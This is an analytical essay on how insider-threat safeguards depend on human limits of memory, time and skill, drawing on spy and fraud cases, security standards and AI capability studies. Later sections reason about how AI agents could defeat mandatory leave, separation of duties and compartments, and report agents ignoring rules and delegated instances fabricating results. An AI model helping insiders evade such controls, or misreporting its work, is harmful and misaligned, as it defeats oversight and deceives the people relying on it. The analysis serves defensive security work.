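Montes was the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and spied for Cuba for about 16 years until her arrest in September 2001. According to the FBI, she memorised details at work instead of carrying documents out of the building, typed them up on a laptop at home and passed them to her handlers on encrypted disks.

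Her memory therefore limited how much she could pass on. If she remembered the equivalent of one page each working day, a made-up figure, she would have delivered about 4,000 pages in 16 years. Her expertise helped, since an analyst who has followed the Cuban military for years can remember a report on it as a few changes to what they already know. Maps, long tables and exact wording would have been much harder to remember.

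However, the risk of discovery limited Montes before her memory did. She could have copied far more by photographing papers or taking them home, but she avoided this because a search might have exposed her. She relied on memory instead, accepting a slower flow of information in return for years of safety.

Montes passed information to Cuba in small amounts but still did considerable harm. She revealed the identities of four American undercover intelligence officers, and four names are easy to remember. Limiting how much information an insider can take protects an organisation's archives much better than its most valuable facts.

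### Edward Snowden and the documents he could not have read

Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2014 that he had gathered them with a web crawler, an ordinary kind of program that follows links and copies what it finds. He could leave it running while he did his job. As a systems administrator he also had unusually broad access, so the program could copy a great deal.

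In 2016 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Edward Snowden had removed more than 1.5 million documents. Reading them at one minute each would have taken 25,000 hours, or twelve and a half years of full-time work. The committee dated the start of his mass downloading to the summer of 2012, less than a year before he left for Hong Kong in May 2013.

Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that he had taken far fewer documents than the government claimed, and that he had left clues so that investigators could tell which documents he had copied and which he had only touched. Keith Alexander, who had recently retired as head of the NSA, partly supported this distinction. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that the agency could count the documents Snowden had touched, more than a million, but could not accurately count the ones he took.

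Whether Snowden had time to review the documents depends on how many he took, which is disputed. He told the *Guardian* in 2013 that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed. That is believable if the collection held some thousands of documents but impossible if it held 1.5 million. If it held 50,000, again a made-up figure, spending a minute on each would have taken about 830 hours, or some twenty hours a week for ten months on top of his job.

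On either count, the crawler automated the copying of documents but not the work of judging them. Reporters at several newspapers spent years deciding what the documents meant and which to publish, much as the buyers in the Bronx and Brooklyn supplied the labour that Philip Cummings lacked. Running the crawler did not take great skill either, and Snowden differed from other people who could have run one mainly in his access.

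### Bruce Ivins and the time it takes to make anthrax powder

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators eventually concluded that the sender was Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He denied it and killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence.

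The Justice Department concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Ivins had acted alone. On skill, it cited his long experience of growing and purifying spores and his control of a flask that investigators had identified as the source of the material in the letters. On time, it cited door records showing that he spent many more evenings and weekends than usual in the high-containment laboratory shortly before the two mailings. Prosecutors argued that he had no good explanation for those hours.

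Some colleagues thought Ivins could not have made the spores. Henry Heine, a microbiologist who had worked with him, told a panel of scientists in April 2010 that making so many would have taken at least a year of intensive work with the laboratory's equipment, and argued that other staff would have noticed. He thus accepted that Ivins had the expertise and access, but claimed that the time needed and the risk of discovery would have stopped him.

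The FBI had asked the National Research Council, an independent body that advises the US government on science, to review the bureau's methods. The council's panel reported its findings in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), which supported neither side's confidence. The panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. It also found no scientific basis for accurately estimating the time or skill needed to prepare the spores. The work might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months, depending on the method used, which is unknown.

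Whether time limited Ivins depends on which estimate is right. At ten hidden hours a week, three eight-hour days of work would take less than three weeks. Three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, would take nearly a year, and the full-time year that Heine estimated would take about four years. Ivins's extra evenings could easily cover the shortest estimate but fell far short of the longest.

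## Where do organisations rely on insiders being limited?

Case files leave out the plans that insiders gave up, so security rules are a useful second source of evidence. Some rules specify how many attackers to expect, how skilled they would be and how long they would work. Other safeguards include no such figures but work only because an insider has to sleep, forgets things and cannot do every colleague's job.

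### The attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has to tell plant owners how strong an attack to prepare for so that they can decide how many guards to hire. It does this through the design basis threat, a general description of the attackers that a plant must defend against "with high assurance". According to the NRC, the description has been in its regulations since 1979.

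eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the online text of section 73.1 of the nuclear regulations, covers two crimes: sabotage that releases radiation, and theft of large amounts of material that could go into a weapon. For both, the attackers have military-style training and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, and they know enough to find the right equipment inside the plant. They may also have inside help. A passive helper supplies information, while an active one might open doors, disable alarms or join the fighting. The list of threats also includes a cyber attack and, in a line of its own, "an internal threat".

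Those three words are all the section contains about an insider acting without outside attackers. An older text, still on the legal website Chan Robles, had slightly more: "an insider, including an employee (in any position)". It also described "a knowledgeable individual" as a possible source of inside help.

In 2007, the NRC deleted the word "individual" from the passage on inside help. Two years earlier, Congress had told the commission to consider twelve factors, including attacks in which several employees help. The commission explains in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice announcing the new rule, that the deletion gave it flexibility over how many people might help. It therefore allowed for a stronger inside threat by allowing for more insiders. The public text does not cover one insider who can do the work of several.

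The notice also describes how the commission decides what attackers to expect. To judge the size of the attacking force, analysts studied hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. To judge tactics, the staff consider what potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. The commission does not try to cover the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks someone could imagine. It also leaves out attacks that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop, such as an airliner flown into a reactor, which it considers a job for the military and aviation authorities.

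The numbers and weapons are in documents that the public cannot see. Those documents may well contain an estimate of what one insider can do, so we can't conclude that the NRC has never considered it. The NRC also has other protections against a lone insider, such as criminal-history checks on people allowed to enter the plant unescorted.

Still, a description based on past attackers tends to lag when attackers' abilities change quickly. The NRC reviews the threat regularly and can revise the secret documents without rewriting the regulation. But reviewers who look for tactics that somebody has used, discussed or trained for would probably miss a new ability until one of those things had happened.

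### Points for time and expertise

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. An evaluator looks for ways to break the product and scores how much each attack would demand of an attacker, called its attack potential. The score is the sum of points for five factors. The product's result depends on the easiest attack that succeeds.

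| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for one month, 7 for two, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for multiple experts |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
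| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if bespoke, 9 if several bespoke items |

These points come from the 2017 revision of the evaluators' handbook. The evaluation company atsec reports in *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) that most new evaluations have had to use the 2022 edition since the end of June 2024. Evaluations that claim exact conformance with a published set of requirements can still start under the older revision until the end of 2026. The 2022 edition keeps the five factors, but anyone scoring a product under it should use the points in its tables.

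A product fails if an attack on it scores 9 or less. A score of 10 to 13 means the product resists attackers with "basic" attack potential, the weakest grade. A score of 14 to 19 means it resists "enhanced-basic" attackers, 20 to 24 "moderate" ones, and 25 or more "high" ones, the strongest grade.

The "multiple experts" level covers attacks whose steps need experts in different fields, such as chip design and cryptography. A group of proficient people still counts as proficient. The standard therefore gives extra points for a combination of skills that one person rarely has, for the same reasons that the inventors Jones studied had to work in bigger teams.

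Suppose a device encrypts the traffic between a bank's offices. The easiest way to break it requires documents that the maker gives only to customers (3 points), a copy of the device, which is easy to get (1), and specialised laboratory equipment (4). That makes 8 points. A chip expert and a cryptographer could do the work in three months, which adds 8 points for expertise and 10 for time. The total is 26, so the device gets the strongest grade.

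As a hypothetical example of the scoring, if one proficient person with an AI system could do the same work in a week, expertise would fall to 3 points and time to 1, reducing the total to 12. The same device would then resist only the weakest attackers.

| | Three months | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple experts | 26 (resists high) | 17 (resists enhanced-basic) |
| One proficient person | 21 (resists moderate) | 12 (resists basic) |

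In this example, saving time does more damage than replacing the experts, because the difference between one month and two is 3 points, while the difference between one expert and multiple experts is only 2.

An insider at the bank may already have the documents and a device to work on. Without the points for knowledge and opportunity, the two experts score 22 and the proficient person with AI scores 8, which is a fail. Evaluators do not usually extend the scoring this way. Many published requirements for network equipment include an assumption that administrators are trustworthy, which excludes the most dangerous insiders from the calculation.

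Some products would keep their grade even if time and expertise added no points to an attack's score. An attack that needs critical secrets (11), a difficult opportunity (10) and specialised equipment (4) scores 25 from those factors alone. The maker of such a product relies on controlling access, so an insider who has that access is a problem with or without AI.

### Five levels of attacker for AI companies

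Theft is a particular worry for AI companies because a model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity" to help companies match their defences to the thieves they expect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel about protecting the techniques behind the models.

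| Level | People | Time | Budget | Access and backing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| 2 | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack tools but no access; insiders have considerable access |
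| 4 | 100 people from several relevant professions | A year | $10 million | State resources such as legal cover |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of publicly known methods | Years | $1 billion | State-level access built over decades |

If "several" means four, a level 2 attack takes about one person-month of work, level 3 takes 40, level 4 takes 1,200 and level 5 takes 48,000. Each level above 2 takes 30 to 40 times as much labour as the one below it. The 2024 definitions use a single scale, which is reasonable as long as labour, skill and money rise together. Software that did expert work cheaply would break that link, because an attacker with a level 2 budget might then have the labour of level 3. That last point is an inference, and the definitions do not account for it.

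The framework puts insiders in level 3, alongside criminal syndicates. It defines an insider as having "significantly less resources and expertise" than the ten professionals but much better access, for example as a senior researcher. The two are grouped together because defending against either costs a company about as much, although some of the measures differ. Security level 2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though the framework describes them as one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Security level 3 is the first meant to stop insiders. A company at this level gives fewer people access to the weights, requires several people to authorise sensitive steps and assumes that an attacker may have access nobody expected.

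The RAND report places insiders at level 3 by weighing their greater access against their lesser skill. If AI supplied the missing expertise, an insider would have the syndicate's skills and a senior researcher's access, which would probably belong somewhere between levels 3 and 4. The report acknowledges that a single scale simplifies things, and it advises companies to adjust their defences when the attacker they fear does not match a level.

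For some kinds of attack, extra skill would make little difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, who rated several methods as feasible even for level 1 attackers. These included using passwords that had been left exposed, exploiting badly configured systems and getting information from former employees. Such methods work because the company has made a mistake. Similarly, most insiders in the bank cases used commands they already knew.

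### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refers to RAND's 2024 guide in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May 2025, contains a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models above a certain level of danger. A company that meets the standard should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees.

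A footnote narrows the last group. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insider risk but leaves "sophisticated" insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, outside the standard. The definitions separate basic from sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, despite the word "sophisticated". A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time, so even a brilliant programmer without access counts as basic.

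In practice, the excluded group is the people best placed to steal the weights. An earlier version of the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's change log. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic says it will keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic also excludes state programmes that target it specifically, along with about ten other groups with similar resources. Its reason is that tests should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase the harm those groups can do. That reason makes sense for a government with a thousand specialists, but it would be much weaker for a lone insider, who has more to gain from a capable model. The footnote does not apply it to insiders.

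Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The industry recommendations go much further on insiders, but they apply only to models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. A developer of such a model should make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use it to bring a catastrophe significantly closer. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It does plan, once models reach that stage, to log all critical development work and have AI search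 the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

Another threshold in the same policy concerns AI that could replace the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Without such a system, according to Anthropic, a well-funded team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's reasoning is that a shortage of skilled people protects the public, and that AI could end that shortage. The passage is about a team, so it is only indirect evidence about a lone insider.

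### Two weeks away from the desk

In December 1996 the Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, issued guidance (SR 96-37) advising banks to keep employees in sensitive positions, such as traders and people who send wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. It reasoned that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer to be present all the time. It also advised that someone else do the absent person's work and that the absence last long enough for pending transactions to clear.

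Mandatory leave works as a safeguard because one person cannot be in two places at once. A fraudster often has to renew a false entry before somebody asks about it, and can't do that while away. Any questions then go to the person covering for them.

Jérôme Kerviel had to work continually to hide his fraud at Société Générale. He took huge positions on the direction of share prices and hid them behind fictitious trades that seemed to cancel the risk. He chose trades for which no confirmation was due until later, then cancelled them and entered new ones before anyone checked. By January 2008 his real positions came to about €50 billion. According to French press reports of his police interviews, he said he had taken only four days off in 2007 and that this should have alerted his managers, because a trader who takes no holiday doesn't want anyone else to look after his trades.

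The American guidance did not apply to his desk in Paris. Two weeks away would probably have exposed him, since some of his false trades would have come due while a colleague was in charge. But the bank's inspectors later counted more than 70 alerts about his trading that staff had failed to pursue far enough. A colleague might have accepted the same sort of explanation as those staff did and let the trades go.

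Required leave also does nothing to disrupt a fraud that continues without any work from the insider. The accountant who put a fake employee on a client's payroll could have taken two weeks off and the pay would still have arrived. The ACFE's fraud studies have for years found smaller losses and quicker detection at organisations with job rotation and compulsory leave, though these organisations probably have other good controls too.

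Technology had already weakened mandatory leave as a safeguard before AI became a concern. John Rusnak of the American bank Allfirst, apparently the unnamed currency trader in the 2004 study of bank insiders, hid losses of $691 million. The official inquiry, led by the former bank regulator Eugene Ludwig, found that the bank had let him trade from home and on holiday with portable software, which defeated the purpose of making him take leave.

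The Federal Reserve advises banks to block an absent employee's remote access and to stop colleagues from carrying out the employee's instructions. Both measures deal with a person who is still giving orders from a distance. An AI agent that the employee set up in advance could renew false entries and answer queries under its own account without further orders, even while the employee was cut off. A bank could close this gap by suspending such accounts along with the employee's, but it would first have to know which accounts belonged to whom. No published case involves an insider using an AI agent this way, so the weakness is inferred from how the safeguards work.

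### Dividing knowledge and dividing authority

Intelligence agencies and companies with trade secrets divide information into compartments, and each employee sees only the compartments they need for their job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this the central principle for protecting AI techniques. At their stricter security levels, fewer people have complete knowledge of a technique.

Compartments mainly limit what insiders can access, however clever they are. But no organisation can seal its compartments completely. Employees hear things in corridors, read minutes and see parts of other people's projects. A person who came across a hundred fragments of information in a year would forget most of them and might never notice that five belonged together.

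The US government has long recognised that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined. Executive Order 13526 (2009), the main order on classified information, allows officials to classify such combinations of unclassified items, but they can do this only for collections they know about. For all the others, an organisation depends on nobody having the time and memory to read everything and connect it. An AI system that can search every shared folder does not have these limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access might pass compartmented information to employees who have no right to it. An employee could then get the information by asking a suitable question, without understanding what to look for.

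The limits of human memory also protect large secrets better than small ones. The same RAND team observes that many AI techniques are compact enough to leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Secrets that small are easy to remember, as were the four names that Ana Montes passed to Cuba, but nobody can memorise the weights of a large model.

Separation of duties divides the authority to act. David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), used the example of buying goods:

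1. One employee authorises the order.
2. Another records that the goods have arrived.
3. A third records the supplier's invoice.
4. A fourth authorises payment, but only if the earlier records agree.

An insider who wants payment for goods that never arrived has to control all four steps. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that collusion would defeat this method.

In principle, this protection does not depend on human limits, because the employee who authorises the order lacks permission to record a delivery, and an AI assistant does not change that. In practice, the employee who authorises payment often works from documents and messages that other people send. To deceive them, a dishonest colleague has to imitate a supplier, a warehouse and an invoice clerk well enough to answer questions from people who do those jobs daily. That used to take wide knowledge as well as nerve. Kerviel could do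 some of it because he had worked in the department that processed traders' deals.

Separation of duties depends on requests arriving at a speed that people can handle, because the people who check also have limited attention. Suppose, for illustration, that someone spends six hours a day approving payments and takes two minutes over each, so they can check 180 a day. If a colleague's AI system submits 1,000 plausible requests in a day, the approver has about 22 seconds for each. If they refuse to rush, the backlog will itself be a warning. But if the organisation measures approvers by how quickly they clear the queue, they will probably sign.

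If the company replaced the four employees with instances of one AI model, it would still have four sets of permissions, but their judgements might not be independent, since the same trick might fool every instance.

### When high costs did the work of a law

Legal scholars studying privacy have noticed that people can rely on something being difficult without realising it. In their work, the person whose limits matter is usually a police officer or a snoop. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the American law professor Harry Surden argued that laws are only one of the things that protect people's privacy. Some intrusions are rare because they are slow, difficult or expensive, and lawmakers may see no need to ban what hardly anybody has the means to do. Surden called these protections structural. A new technology can remove one without any change in the law or any debate about whether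 people wanted to keep it.

In 1989, the US Supreme Court rejected a request by journalists for a man's FBI criminal record. Most of the information was already public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court refused partly because finding scattered papers by hand is very different from getting one computer summary, and it said the scattered papers had "practical obscurity". The same obscurity protects fragments of a company's secrets from a curious employee.

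*United States v. Jones* (2012) is the best-known example. Without a valid warrant, police attached a satellite tracking device to a car used by a suspected drug dealer and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Constitution, but they gave different reasons. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, said that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team of officers, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Police would have done that only in an unusually important investigation, so drivers had little reason to worry.

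Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated the value of that protection in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014) by comparing the costs of surveillance methods. A covert pursuit by five officers in cars cost $275 an hour, or about $185,000 over 28 days. Tracking by satellite device for the same period cost about 36 cents an hour, or about $240 in total. They suggested a rule of thumb that courts should suspect a violation of privacy when a new method is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. Satellite tracking was more than 700 times cheaper than the pursuit.

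Courts have since taken some notice of cost. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that such tracking had become easy and cheap compared with older methods.

This argument can be extended to insiders, though the privacy scholars did not do so. The employer is then in the position of the driver, and the insider is in the position of the police. If AI reduces the effort of impersonating forty suppliers, the employer loses a protection it never chose.

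The comparison is imperfect because an employer can watch its staff, whereas the driver could not watch the police. Cheap software makes this easier too. An organisation that once read a small sample of its logs might now have software examine all of them, as Anthropic plans to. Bankston and Soltani's method would need two prices, one for the insider's work and one for the employer's checking, and nobody has published both for insider cases.

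### Deliberate and accidental reliance

It matters whether a safeguard's designers meant to rely on human limits, mostly because they can update an assumption only if they know about it. A reasonable test of intent is whether they gave the limit as a reason or put it into a definition.

| Safeguard | Human limit involved | Deliberate or accidental? |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat | Attackers' numbers, training and knowledge | Deliberate for outside attackers; unknown for a lone insider, because the details are secret |
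| Attack potential | Attackers' time and expertise | Deliberate |
| RAND's levels | Insiders' lesser skill and resources | Deliberate |
| ASL-3 scope (2025) | None stated, since the definitions rest on access | Deliberate exclusion; any reliance on insiders' lack of skill is inference |
| Required leave | The fraudster has to be present | Deliberate; its weakness against AI agents is inference |
| Compartments | Memory, and time to combine fragments | Division of access is deliberate; reliance on memory is accidental, by inference |
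| Separation of duties | Knowledge of other people's jobs, and a human pace of requests | Division of authority is deliberate; the rest is accidental, by inference |
| Privacy through cost | Hours of police work | Largely accidental, on Surden's account |

The table makes the division look tidier than it is. The Common Criteria deliberately counts months of expert labour in its ratings, but a bank that buys a highly rated device may not know this, and so may rely by accident on a limit that the evaluator relied on deliberately.

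For the accidental cases, the evidence is reasoning about how the safeguard works. An organisation could test this reasoning on a control such as its payment approvals. It could give a trusted tester an ordinary clerk's permissions and compare how many false payments get through with and without the help of an AI system.

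## Do AI systems have the same limits on skill, attention and hours?

One AI model has usable skill in far more fields than any employee, though its skill varies sharply from task to task. It can process very large amounts of text but can still lose track of an instruction halfway through a job. It doesn't tire, but each hour of its work costs money, and longer tasks are more likely to go wrong.

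### Skill

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The scores illustrate how narrow human expertise is. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have scored about 25%.

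The best system that Rein and colleagues tested, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that, on a harder subset of the questions, its o1 model had outscored experts the company recruited. A single model could then compete with three kinds of specialist, which hardly any person could do. But these were multiple-choice questions with known answers, unlike the tasks involved in committing fraud.

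Persuasion is a very different skill, which an insider might want when they need a colleague's signature. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international contest. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers.

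In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The models seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54, and took less than a second. When the researchers limited a model to replies of roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well.

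These results come from text chats between strangers. The experiments did not test the advantage an employee has when she asks a favour of someone she has worked beside for ten years. The effect on opinions also shrank to about 2 points when the researchers contacted people five to ten months later. That decline would matter to a political campaign but hardly at all to a fraudster who needs an approval the same afternoon.

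The persuaders were general models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which can also write software and answer chemistry questions. But a model that is good at many things isn't necessarily the best at each, and this is clearest in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers about AI, with one agent working on each. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit to pay for the model, rented computers for experiments and open access to the web.

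The agents did all the engineering by themselves. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped them after small, weak tests, then spent most of their time defending negative results.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which the team says could have affected its interpretation. The team repeated one of the two experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in much the same ways.

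Newer evidence supports them on judgement. In November 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR had spent August to October inside Anthropic, where staff said research advanced mainly with AI help rather than through work AI did entirely alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

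AI agents' skill also varies widely within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks at the company without human help, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more of the breakdown. The rows below group the tasks in two overlapping ways.

| Type of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed alone |
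|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

When a plan needs several of these skills, the weakest one matters most. Suppose a saboteur had to monitor one training run, launch another and alter the code that runs finished models. At these rates, and if the steps succeed or fail independently, an agent would manage all three about 7% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that to about 9%, and perfect coding to about 28%. A human specialist's weak spots usually lie outside their field, where a manager would expect them, but it is harder to guess which parts of a plan an AI agent would fail at.

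The research results are more relevant to inventors than to insiders. In the bank cases, most insiders needed only commands they already used at work. An agent that is competent in twenty fields but brilliant in none could carry out many such schemes. Weak judgement would matter more in a new kind of attack, where no one has written down what counts as success and the agent has to notice that its approach is failing.

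### Attention

A person can keep about four items in mind at once. The nearest equivalent for a model is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes its instructions, any documents it has opened and its own earlier output. Several developers offer windows of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 750,000 English words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much.

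Martin and Mercer expect an AI insider to be harder to detect partly because it can take in and analyse so much information. A congressional committee said that Edward Snowden took 1.5 million documents, which is more than he would have had time to read. If the average document had 1,000 words, the collection would be about 2 billion tokens, enough to fill a 1-million-token context window 2,000 times. At a hypothetical but plausible price of $5 per million tokens, a model could read everything once for $10,000.

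It would read them in 2,000 separate batches, though, and would therefore miss connections between documents in different batches. To compare everything directly, it could fill half of each window with one batch and half with another. That would mean 4,000 smaller batches and about 8 million pairs, at a cost of $40 million. Nobody would do this, so an agent would instead take notes on each batch or use a search index. It would then find a connection only if the notes included the right detail or the search used the right words. Scattered secrets therefore lose much, but not all, of the protection they had from human forgetfulness.

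Reading is easy to scale up because many people or AI instances can share the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this point about searching for needles in a 10-million-word haystack. METR does not count such a search as a long task, however many hours it takes in total. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

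Keeping watch can also be split among AI instances. Radar operators got worse within half an hour, but an organisation can switch to a new instance every ten minutes. Agents at OpenAI did better at monitoring training runs than at any other listed task, although the company's figures do not show whether they got worse during a long watch.

AI agents have more trouble with jobs that have many connected steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with lacking the skill or knowledge for any single step. Part of the reason is that a long job overflows the context window. The software around the model then usually replaces the older text with a summary (called compaction), and any detail the summary omits is lost unless the agent saved it elsewhere.

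Kirgis and colleagues traced how this affected agents' adherence to instructions over six days. Early on, the agents acknowledged that they had to spend a minimum time exploring ideas, but they later ignored the rule. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which the agents had known about from the start, and the conference would have rejected them unread. In the repeat experiment, software showed GPT-5.6 Sol a file of instructions at every turn, but the draft still had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

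The same agents often checked their work carefully. On five occasions, instances to which they had delegated jobs made up or misreported results, and each time the coordinating agent, which had orders to double-check, caught the error. But one agent saved an access token, a kind of password, among the project's files. A human saboteur can make the same sort of mistake, as the administrator who framed his supervisor did when he forgot to delete one log. A secret plan contains many small instructions, such as which log to clear and which name never to use, and an agent that leaves one out of a summary may expose itself.

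### Hours

An AI agent's ability to work through the night doesn't tell us how large a job it can finish. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours don't describe how long the model can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at much faster than people do.

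To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to complete each task and records how long they take. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. For a success rate of 80%, t has to be h / 4^(1/k).

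Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours and k is 1. The horizon is then 4 hours at 80% success, just under two hours at 90%, and about ten minutes at 99%. METR publishes only the 50% and 80% horizons, because measuring the 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The shorter horizons at high success rates are more relevant to a saboteur with one chance at a live system than to a software company, which can discard failures and so get a lot of value from an agent that fails half the time.

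METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated that OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about 110 minutes. It found that this task length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 for the best models. The paper attributes the growth mostly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. By the November 2026 update, the usual estimate was a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America.

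In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This is probably because, when a model solves nearly every task in a set, the position of the fitted curve depends only on its few failures on the longest tasks, so one faulty task can move the estimate by hours. That March, METR had also corrected a calculation mistake that affected earlier figures. The November update added tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that models' capabilities are getting harder to measure.

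*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily at other lengths. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the number of times the horizon has doubled a poor guide to progress, at least for short tasks.

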